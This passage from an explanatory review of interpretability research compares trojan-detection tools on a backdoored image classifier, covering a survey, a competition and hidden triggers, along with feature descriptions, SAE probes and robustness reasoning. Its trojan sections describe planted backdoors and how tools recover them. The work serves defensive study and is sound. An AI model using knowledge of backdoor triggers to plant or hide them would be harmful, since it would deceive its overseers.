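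That calculation applies only to these 12 trojans. To know whether pooling would help on others, we have to treat the 12 as a small sample of possible trojans. The combined survey beat RFLA-Perturb on six trojans and lost to it on six, with differences ranging from +33 points for the apple to −20 for the clownfish. The differences vary so much that the standard error of their average is about 5 points, so the lead would have had to be about 11 points to be significant. Surveying more people would barely lower that threshold, since most of the variation is between trojans. Detecting a true gain of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 100 trojans.

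On each of the 12 trojans, at least one tool alone scored higher than all nine together, so the results do not suggest that people recognised triggers by combining clues from several tools. Pooling helped because the combined survey rarely failed badly on a trojan that some tool could reveal. An investigator who picked one of the nine tools at random would average 29%, so pooling is valuable for someone who does not know which tool to trust.

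Someone who always picked the best tool for each trojan would average 72%, or 89% without the style trojans. In the combined survey, which showed people the results of all nine tools, the average without the style trojans was 70%. Picking the best of nine noisy scores exaggerates the gap somewhat, but some of the losses are too large to be noise. People identified the donut 86% of the time from RFLA-Gen's images alone and 45% of the time with all nine tools. For the smiley emoji, the rate fell from 97% with class CPPN alone to 70% with all nine. The unsuccessful tools presumably produced misleading images that distracted people from the good ones. Casper and colleagues did not try combining only the two or three best tools, which might have kept most of the coverage with fewer distractions.

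Even the small lead over RFLA-Perturb is hard to attribute to variety, because people in the combined survey saw many more images per question than the other groups did.

### The style trojans

The combined survey averaged 7.5% on the four style trojans, which is below chance. These were among the most reliable trojans in the network, so weak effects cannot explain the failure. Most of the tools were better suited to finding local features than changes to an entire image. Casper and colleagues adapted TABOR to alter the whole image for these trojans, but its results resembled random noise. TABOR scored 45% on jellybeans, the highest of any tool on a style trojan. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like the right answer than the alternatives did.

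Pooling can only help if at least one tool reveals something useful. The tools failed on the same style trojans, so they could not compensate for one another. Casper, Yun and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to make a style interpretable, or that these particular triggers may be too hard for survey participants to recognise. In the first case investigators need a different kind of tool, while in the second they may need more expertise or a better way of presenting the images.

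All nine tools synthesise features or, like SNAFUE, start from synthesised ones, so the experiment did not test combining synthesis with probes or ordinary exemplar analysis. Exemplars might have helped find the natural-object trojans, because forks and apples appear in ordinary photographs. Ranking a large set of photographs by their "cicada" score could have brought up pictures of forks, and might have shown whether the two kinds of tool miss the same trojans.

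Research on trojan detection gives some reason to expect different kinds of tool to have different weaknesses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes two main strategies. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network to the trigger, much as the nine tools do. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the network's parameters without running any inputs. Trigger inversion arguably did better in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but it requires much more computation. Weight analysis is fast and did best on smaller models when researchers had a reference set of networks for comparison. Weight analysis might flag a network with a style trojan even if no tool can visualise the style, though the investigator would still have to find the trigger. Reese and colleagues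 also found that a technique that works on images often fails on language, so tools that complement each other in an image classifier may not do so in a language model.

### Attribution on the patch trojans

Casper and colleagues tested attribution separately and under easier conditions. Attribution needs an image to explain, so they supplied images that contained the trigger. They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 photographs with trojan patches, using the ResNet-50 and a second classifier, VGG-19, trojaned with the same patches. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and the true location of the patch.

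The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without consulting the network. A method that cannot beat it on this test has given no evidence of revealing anything about the network. *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper's master's thesis, concludes that most of the methods consistently failed to do better. Five, including simple saliency maps, had a modest advantage on average. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat the baseline consistently. Occlusion has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together.

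These results are correlations with a location, so they can't be compared directly with the survey scores. No survey participant received an attribution map alongside the synthesised images, so the value of combining them is unknown. The two kinds of tool could in principle help at different stages of an investigation. Synthesis can suggest a trigger when the investigator has no examples of it, and occlusion can then check which part of a suspicious photograph affects the output.

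### The follow-up competition

From September 2023 to March 2024, Casper and others ran a competition on the same network for SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The main challenge was to beat the combined survey's 49% with a new method. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers showed these to 100 people. The organisers' ranking on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page lists four successful entries.

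Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of RFLA-Gen. They compared the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's to find classes that the trojan had made the network confuse. They also trained the generator several times and kept the most effective patches. With ten images per trojan, RFLA-Gen2 alone outperformed the pooled images of all nine earlier tools. This weakens the case for large combinations on this benchmark, although nobody tested whether adding a second tool to RFLA-Gen2 would have raised its score.

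FEUD, the second-placed entry, synthesised a patch, used a CLIP-based tool to describe it in words, and gave both the patch and the description to an image generator to produce a clearer picture. The captions in Moore and Shriver's code repository were right for the clownfish ("a picture of a clown fish in the water"), green star, fork and donut patches. They were wrong for all four style trojans. The wood grain caption, for example, described birds on a branch. If the synthesised patch fails to capture the trigger, the later stages can turn it into a clear picture of the wrong thing.

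TextCAVs, the third-placed entry, returned words instead of pictures. Its developer, Angus Nicolson, trained a linear layer to convert CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then calculated how sensitive a class score was to that direction. To find the trojans, he looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network more than a clean one. The fourth entry, Prototype Generation, optimised pixels directly with few constraints and rewarded variety among the images.

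Three of the four entries therefore combined several components, but each produced a single output. None showed people the results of several separate interpretability tools, and the organisers scored the entries individually. Casper, Yun and colleagues report that no entry Pareto dominated another, meaning that none matched or beat another on every measure. They also found that, across the 2023 experiment and the competition, several methods had helped people identify all the patch and natural-object trojans, while the style trojans remained hard to identify.

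In a second challenge, entrants could use any method to find four more natural-object trojans, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Yun and colleagues and Nicolson found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The FEUD and Prototype Generation teams each found three. The FEUD team guessed a basket instead of the carrot, and the Prototype Generation team guessed a Christmas tree instead of the potted plant, so their guesses together covered all four triggers. A fifth entrant, who used SNAFUE, found only the spoon, which all the others had also found. An investigator who pooled the guesses would have included the wrong ones too, and would have had to test each candidate on the network.

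TextCAVs did better in this challenge than in the survey. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes the method's competition results as mixed, while *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the discovery of the secret trojans as a sign of its potential for interactive debugging. In the survey, people saw only the top five concepts for each class, selected automatically. An expert using the tool directly can discard irrelevant concepts and test new words as they come to mind.

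## When a second tool adds information and when it repeats the first

The combined trojan survey could not separate the value of a second kind of evidence from the value of having more evidence. Three other lines of research come closer, but only one found a clear gain. It combined information about what activates a unit with information about what the unit does to a language model's output. Of the other two, one mixed synthetic images with exemplars while keeping the number of images fixed, and the other added SAEs to a set of ordinary probes.

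### Exemplars and synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) first measured how much each kind of image helps people on its own. They used InceptionV1, the classifier in which Olah and colleagues had studied both kinds. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activated it strongly, so guessing would succeed half the time.

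With synthetic images, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With exemplars, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking for experts and lay participants. Exemplars also did better when people saw just one strongly activating image, by 73% to about 64%. Exemplars had an advantage because the photographs participants judged came from the same dataset and the same extremes of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that investigators mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. They also mention an earlier suggestion that the two kinds of image together might provide "synergistic information", and propose testing it.

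A year later, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to reward the supposed strength of synthesis, its ability to isolate the causes of an activation. In photographs, dog eyes usually appear on dog faces, so exemplars may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. Someone who knows that a channel detects eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

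Zimmermann and colleagues recruited five groups of 50 people online and varied the reference images each group saw: nine synthetic images, nine exemplars, five exemplars and four synthetic images, exemplars blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or no images. The mixed group saw more varied images than the first two groups, but the same number.

The variety did not help. People with no reference images answered correctly 60% of the time, and each of the four groups with images scored between 66% and 68%. Only the differences from the group without images were statistically significant. The two lead researchers took the test in every condition and scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so participants' carelessness does not explain the result.

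Individual answers suggest why the mixture made so little difference. People in the mixed group tended to choose similarly to people who saw only exemplars, whereas people who saw only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that photographs give people more consistent information because they are more familiar. If so, the mixed group may have relied on its five exemplars and paid little attention to the synthetic images.

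Still, the experiment is fairly weak evidence that the two tools are redundant. Reference images of any kind raised the score by only about seven points, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was roughly 2 to 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points from mixing. The task also showed no clear difference between exemplars and synthetic images, although exemplars had scored ten points higher in the first study and did better again when the researchers repeated that study's task online. A task that doesn't show which tool is better is unlikely to show whether the two work well together. The task may have been insensitive partly because people could answer many questions without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%. The patches were also all 90 pixels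 square, which limited how precisely they could cover a feature.

Zimmermann and colleagues gave the mixed group four synthetic images in place of four exemplars. Borowski and colleagues had found that performance improves with more images, especially more exemplars. An investigator who already has nine exemplars can usually generate nine synthetic images and keep all the exemplars, and Zimmermann's result doesn't rule out a benefit from doing so. It does suggest that an investigator with time to look at only nine images gains little by mixing the two kinds.

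### What activates a unit and what it promotes

Exemplars and synthetic images both show how the input affects a unit, but neither directly shows what the network does once the unit is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) combines evidence about inputs and outputs in language models. One unit activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. When it is active, the model becomes more likely to write about war. An investigator might call it a business unit from the exemplars alone or a war unit from the outputs alone. Together, the two results indicate that the unit promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

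The standard automated method, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call MaxAct, is exemplar analysis for text. It searches a large dataset for the passages that most activate a unit, then gives them to a second language model, the explainer, which describes what they have in common. The researchers added two methods based on outputs.

The first, VocabProj, uses the model's own final step. To choose the next token, a language model normalises its final activation vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj puts the unit's direction v through the same calculation:

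w = W_U · LayerNorm(v).

The largest entries of w correspond to the tokens the unit most promotes, and the smallest to those it most suppresses. The explainer receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. The method takes one matrix multiplication and no dataset, but it leaves out what later layers do with the unit's activation.

For the second method, TokenChange, the researchers ran 32 random passages through the model and recorded the scores of all possible next tokens. They then ran the passages again while holding the unit's activation at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's score. They ranked the tokens by average change and gave the explainer the 20 at each end of the list. TokenChange therefore measures a causal effect that VocabProj estimates from the weights.

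Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, another language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more strongly on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other randomly chosen units. A judge model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

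They applied these tests to about 12,000 units in four models. Among the single methods, exemplar descriptions usually did best on the input test, and output-based descriptions did best on the output test. For SAE units in the residual stream of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, exemplar descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared to 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. (The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to.) Combining methods raised the pass rate on both tests by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method. On the input test, exemplars alone passed about 57% of the time, and combining them with either output method raised this to 67%.

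As expected, information about outputs improves the score on the output test. The gain on the input test is more interesting, because that test covers only what activates the unit. Some of this gain may come from the length of the descriptions. The input test uses the highest activation anywhere in a sentence, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the unit. Giving the explainer twice as many exemplars would have shown how much a fuller description helps without a second tool.

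The results for individual neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, nearly provide that control. For these neurons, the researchers also had descriptions from MaxAct++, a more elaborate version of the exemplar method that generates several descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test. The 95% confidence intervals extend 1 to 2 points either side.

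| Information used | Passed the input test (%) |
|---|---|
| Exemplars (MaxAct) | 85.6 |
| Exemplars, best of several descriptions (MaxAct++) | 89.8 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | 72.4 |
| Exemplars and VocabProj | 86.7 |
| Exemplars and TokenChange | 87.2 |
| All three, from raw data | 86.2 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 84.9 |

On this test, putting more effort into the exemplars helped more than adding either output method or both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that MaxAct++ probably did best because its selection step optimises for what the input test measures. On the output test, the output-based methods still did better. An investigator who wants to know what triggers a neuron might therefore do best to spend the extra time on exemplars, while one who intends to steer the model also needs to know about outputs.

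#### Why summarising lost information

The last two rows of the table show two ways of combining the methods. In the first, the explainer was given the activating passages and the token lists together and wrote one description. In the second, the researchers joined the finished descriptions end to end. Descriptions written from the raw data generally did better on the input test, while the joined descriptions consistently did best on the output test. The researchers also had a language model summarise the separate descriptions into one, which made the text more cohesive but did worse in every case.

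A likely reason is that a summariser sees only the descriptions from earlier steps. Given "business competition" and "war", it might produce "conflict", which fits both but omits that the unit connects a particular setting with a particular theme. An explainer with the raw data can check the passages and find that the war words would fit there. Joined descriptions may be clumsy, but they keep both clues for later use.

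#### How often the two sides differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the exemplar and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 units by hand to see how much the second tool added. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the units. For another 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the war unit. In one of these, the exemplars were about political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months. For a further 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the exemplar description, and for the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. The sample contained only descriptions that passed both tests, so these proportions may not hold for units that either method described badly.

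The output methods can also provide information about units for which exemplar analysis returns nothing. Researchers call an SAE unit dead if no passage in the dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead units in Gemma-2 and wrote 1,600 candidate prompts for each, using the tokens and descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange. They activated 62% of the dead units in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. That is an unusual input, and with so many attempts some units might have activated by luck, so these percentages don't measure how many of the units matter in ordinary use. They do show that some units called dead can be activated by inputs missing from the dataset.

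### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

In the third line of research, the first tool already worked very well. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy, and whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran each text through the larger Gemma-2-9B and tried to predict the answer from one layer's activations at the last token.

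An SAE probe uses the SAE's units instead of the raw activations. The researchers passed the activations through an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those units. They hoped that if one of the units already represented "basketball player", the probe would need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained without the SAE, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

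They scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To decide whether SAE probes were worth having, they imagined a practitioner with a quiver of arrows, each arrow being a type of probe. For each task, the procedure is:

1. Train every probe in the quiver and measure its AUC on validation data.
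2. Select the probe with the highest validation AUC.
3. Record that probe's AUC on separate test data.
4. Repeat with the SAE probes added to the quiver, and subtract the first test score from the second.

The difference measures how much SAE probes add for someone who must choose one probe without seeing the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

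Adding an option can lower the score because validation data are noisy. Suppose an ordinary probe's true AUC is 0.90 and an SAE probe's is 0.88. On some tasks the SAE probe will score higher on validation data by chance, and the practitioner will lose 0.02 AUC by choosing it. Adding several SAE probes at once, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, makes this mistake more likely. They acknowledge that this puts SAE probes at a disadvantage, but they also compared the best probe of each kind directly, and the SAE probes still scored lower on average.

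SAEs had seemed most likely to help when the data were poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples, with as few as 5% of the examples in one class, and with up to half of the labels flipped. In some of these settings the quiver selected SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, but average performance did not improve. They also tested eight tasks whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and ordinary probes again generalised better overall. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE unit had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. The unit responded to the English phrase, so the probe that depended on it also failed on the French text.

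#### The effect of a weak baseline

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Their probes used each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they tried this kind of pooling on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

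But the SAE probes were now reading the whole text and their competitors were not. Taking the highest value of each raw activation works poorly, since a single neuron need not stand for anything. The researchers therefore built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. If x_t is the activation vector at token t, its output is

Σ_t softmax_t(x_t · q) (x_t · v),

where q is a learned direction that decides how much weight each token gets, and v is a learned direction that scores it. Once the quiver included this probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent benefit of the second tool had come from a handicap on the first.

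Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion at OpenAI. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million units to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes with pooling outperformed probes on raw activations, and Tillman and Mossing recommend them when running the model again is impractical. However, their raw probes used either the last token or the highest value of each activation, without learned attention weights, so the comparison may favour the SAE for the same reason as before.

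Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies. They agree that the choice of baseline matters, but caution that it may not explain every difference between papers, which also vary in their models, data, classifiers and methods of selecting units. Nobody has yet rerun the favourable and unfavourable studies under the same conditions.

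#### Whether better SAEs would help

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released over about 14 months. Newer types tended to perform slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a newer type that clearly beat earlier SAEs on a separate benchmark, SAEBench, but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

An SAE might fail on these tasks because they don't match the concepts the language model really uses, and no one knows what those concepts are. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from a known set of features. Ordinary probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where F1 combines false alarms and misses and a perfect score is 1. The best SAE reached about 0.88, so current SAEs are imperfect even when the features are known.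 The result also suggests that better SAEs would have limited value for this purpose, because a perfect one could have beaten the probes by only 0.026, at least with the two million sampled activations the experiment used.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these experiments tested SAEs on the wrong task. In a detection task, someone names the concept beforehand and supplies labelled examples, as with the basketball players. In a discovery task, the researcher has to find the concept, such as a feature of news headlines that predicts how many people will click on them. An ordinary probe cannot help until someone proposes a feature to test, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates.

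Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the units that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe those units. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or applying the same selection to the original representations, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

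Peng and colleagues add that an SAE can help researchers discover concepts even when its faults make it unsuitable for detecting them. If a unit for "protest" misses a third of the headlines about protests, a classifier built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who has learned from the unit that protests might matter can label all the headlines directly, without the SAE. Labeling them should also reveal whether the lead was false.

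Kantamneni and colleagues examined two discoveries made with SAEs. In the first, they noticed that one SAE unit activated on many sentences that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct but that looked ungrammatical. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. In the second, a unit that seemed to separate AI-written text from human text responded mostly to punctuation, because the AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop. The researchers then found that ordinary logistic regression could expose both problems.

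Kantamneni and colleagues count it against SAEs that ordinary probes could find the same things. But the SAE units prompted both discoveries, and the researchers checked the ordinary probes only once they knew what to look for. The comparison therefore shows that the ordinary probes contained the evidence, but not that anyone would have noticed it there. The researchers grant that SAEs have a practical advantage in ready-made labels for their units, and that an ordinary probe finds only the single most relevant broad feature while an SAE can separate several. The grammar unit also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, although the two were about equally accurate over the whole corrected test set.

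The distinction between discovery and detection fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. They acknowledge that some researchers may think the most important problems, such as steering a model towards a chosen behaviour, involve known concepts. They also acknowledge that others may find the division too sharp, since SAEs have had some success with known concepts too. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat exploration as a separate use that poor prediction results do not rule out.

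Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used SAEs to find units that changed when a language model learned to process images, then added the directions of some of those units to ordinary steering. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary steering at one layer, by an average of 3.6% on questions about spatial relations and 1.8% on reading text in images. Their method also steered at several layers, so these figures do not isolate the SAE's contribution.

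### What separates the gain from the null results

The most obvious difference is whether the second tool had access to something the first did not. A unit's activation depends on the input through the layers before it and affects the output through the layers after it. Exemplars and synthetic images both sample the relationship between input and activation, near the activation's maximum. VocabProj and TokenChange sample the relationship between activation and output.

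An SAE adds even less new information to a probe on the same layer. It computes its units from the layer's activations alone, so it can't contain information that those activations lack, and Peng and colleagues note that its reconstruction loses some. A probe trained on SAE units could still outperform an ordinary probe if the units make a pattern easier to learn from limited data, which was the hope behind the quiver experiment. That advantage is much less certain than the advantage of new information, and it shrinks as the ordinary probe gets more data or a better design.

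A comparison in the experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues supports this explanation. VocabProj and TokenChange both describe outputs, and the researchers noticed that their descriptions were often similar. On the Llama neurons, the two together passed the input test 72.4% of the time, between their separate scores of 71.2% and 74.0%. On the Gemma-2 residual units, the pair passed 53% of the time, while exemplars paired with either of them passed 67% of the time. Adding a second tool to either one helped much more when it described the unit's inputs than when it also described outputs.

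Tillman and Mossing got considerably better results from probes by first adding a question to the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and then probing the model's activations just before it answered. The question makes the model compute something it might not have otherwise, so the probe has new activations to read. This method requires an extra run of the model, but it helped most when labelled data were scarce or the test data differed from the training data, conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues had got disappointing results from SAE probes.

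New information also has to matter for the task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an output test, so a description of inputs alone was bound to do badly for units like the war unit. Zimmermann and colleagues asked only about inputs, so knowing what a channel contributes to the classifier's decision would probably not have helped their participants. In the quiver experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues supplied the concept and the labels, which left nothing for an SAE to discover. If they had instead counted the unsuspected faults people found in a dataset, the same SAE might have had a positive marginal value.

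Giving the explainer output information raised the input scores on Gemma-2 by about ten points, which fits this account less well. One possible reason is that what activates a unit is often related to what it promotes, as it was for the 41% of hand-checked units with similar input and output descriptions. The token list can then serve as a second, noisier clue to the inputs, which helps most when the exemplars are unreliable. Exemplar descriptions passed the input test only 57% of the time on the Gemma-2 units, compared with 86% on the Llama neurons, where adding output information raised the score by less than two points.

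These explanations come from comparing three lines of research that differ in many other ways, including whether people or language models interpreted the results. A more direct test would use one set of language-model units and give every investigator the same exemplars, then give some of them more exemplars, others synthesised inputs, and others a list of promoted tokens. All of them would predict what activates each unit and what happens when someone amplifies it. If access to a different side of the unit matters most, the token lists should help most in predicting the effects of amplification. When the original exemplars were already reliable, the extra exemplars should help at least as much as the token lists in predicting what activates the unit.

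## Agreement and disagreement between tools as evidence

A second tool that only repeats the first tool's finding adds no coverage, but it can make the finding more credible. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues similarly that if different interpretations of a model's behaviour are each robust and faithful to the model, they should share some insights, even when their methods emphasise different things. Such agreement is weaker evidence the more often the tools would also agree on a false finding.

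### The argument and its premises

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the results in one table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a more general version, robustness analysis, in 1981. He argued that we have more reason to think something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways, and warned that methods that look independent may share a flaw.

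For the argument to apply to interpretability tools, they must address the same claim, each must be better than chance at detecting whether the claim is true, and they must not tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers often use tools that test different claims without noticing the difference. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the questions of whether a network represents some information, whether it uses that information, what role a component plays, and how the components' roles depend on one another. A probe can show that a layer represents dogs, and an ablation can show that the network uses a particular unit to recognise them, but each result supports a different claim.

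Even results described with the same word can make different claims. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output, but they measure this in many ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight criteria and argues that the word leaves several choices open. One criterion tests whether attribution scores predict how much the output changes when someone alters the input. Another tests only whether the scores and the changes are correlated, so an attribution map could get a perfect result even if every score were ten times too large. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods for models that read documents, found five faithfulness metrics that ranked the methods similarly and two that correlated with none of the others.

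Campbell and Fiske's matrix can expose such problems. As *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) summarises it, measurements of the same concept should correlate strongly across methods, and more strongly than measurements of different concepts. Researchers also check whether measurements of different concepts correlate suspiciously well when they share a method. Suppose someone uses exemplars, and then synthetic images, to score how strongly each of 200 units responds to dogs and to cars. If the exemplar scores for dogs correlate better with the exemplar scores for cars than with the synthetic scores for dogs, the exemplar method may mostly be measuring how active each unit is in general.

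A tool is better than chance if it reports a finding more often when the finding is true than when it is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper describes how saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

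In the paper's example, a probe and a simple correlation analysis both found signs of sentiment in the activations of a random language model given 300 sentences from film reviews. The two methods agreed even though the model had no learned mechanism to find. A random network still passes on some information about the words in a sentence, and any method that only reads activations can pick this up. The paper treats this as an easy case because a standard correction for testing many correlations removes the false finding. In harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

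### How much agreement is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 units detect dogs, so the prior probability that any one unit is a dog detector is 10%. A tool flags 80% of the dog detectors and 20% of the other units, so its likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. It flags 80 dog detectors and 180 other units, so a flagged unit has an 80/260, or about 31%, chance of being a dog detector.

A second tool has the same error rates. If the two tools err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the odds after both tools flag a unit are

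(1/9) × 4 × 4 = 16/9,

which is a probability of 64%. If the tools make exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 31%. The table also gives three cases in between.

| How the errors are related | Dog detectors that both tools flag | Other units that both flag | Chance that such a unit detects dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Second tool copies the first half the time | 72 | 108 | 40% |
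| Identical | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Same misses, independent false alarms | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| Same false alarms, independent misses | 64 | 180 | 26% |

A moderate amount of copying removes nearly three-quarters of the benefit. The last two rows show that the harm comes from shared false alarms. If the tools only miss the same dog detectors, their agreement is slightly better evidence than if they were fully independent. If they raise the same false alarms, a unit that both flag is less likely to be a dog detector than a unit that one tool flags when the other's result is unknown. Investigators could estimate the overlap by running both tools on networks that lack the property, such as randomised ones, and counting how often both tools raise the same false alarm.

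*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) uses the same calculation to combine human judgements about whether an image contains a concept such as "lizard". The online raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. If 1% of images contain the concept, one "yes" raises the probability that it is present to 6%, two raise it to 31% and three to 75%. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, but different raters may well misjudge the same image.

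Tools are less likely to share false alarms if they fail for different reasons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) lists the main weakness of each family of tools. Probes and SAEs have much the same weakness, since both can pick out things that play no causal role in the network. The weakness of perturbation methods is that they create inputs unlike any the network normally receives. A perturbation test is therefore a better check on a probe or an SAE than those two are on each other.

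### Curve detectors

The most thorough case of agreement between tools concerns ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that each neuron detects curves of a particular orientation. They chose to study curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons represent meaningful features, and partly because artificial curves are easy to generate for experiments.

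"Curve Detectors" divides the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims. The neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something correlated with them (causality), they respond to many kinds of curve (generality), they have no meaningful second function (purity), and together they cover all orientations (family).

Most of the tests concern a single neuron. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded variety among the images. They also sampled photographs from the neuron's whole range of activation. Curves like the synthesised ones produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly tilted produced weaker activations. Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most showed clocks, so those photographs alone would also have been consistent with a clock detector. Attribution to the previous layer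 showed that the neuron responded to the curves in the images.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the categories separated cleanly by activation. Some images with no obvious curve still activated the neuron, but attribution revealed subtle curves in many of them. When the researchers rotated photographs, each of the ten neurons responded most at its own orientation, and as the angle changed, its activation fell while the next neuron's rose. They also drew artificial curves, varying the orientation, radius and colour. Simple drawings raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. In a follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network.

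These tests are more convincing than their number alone would make them, because several address a specific weakness of another. The drawings, for example, contain no clocks, so they rule out the clock explanation independently of attribution. A mistaken finding would have to hold up across photographs, synthesised images and plain drawings. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big."

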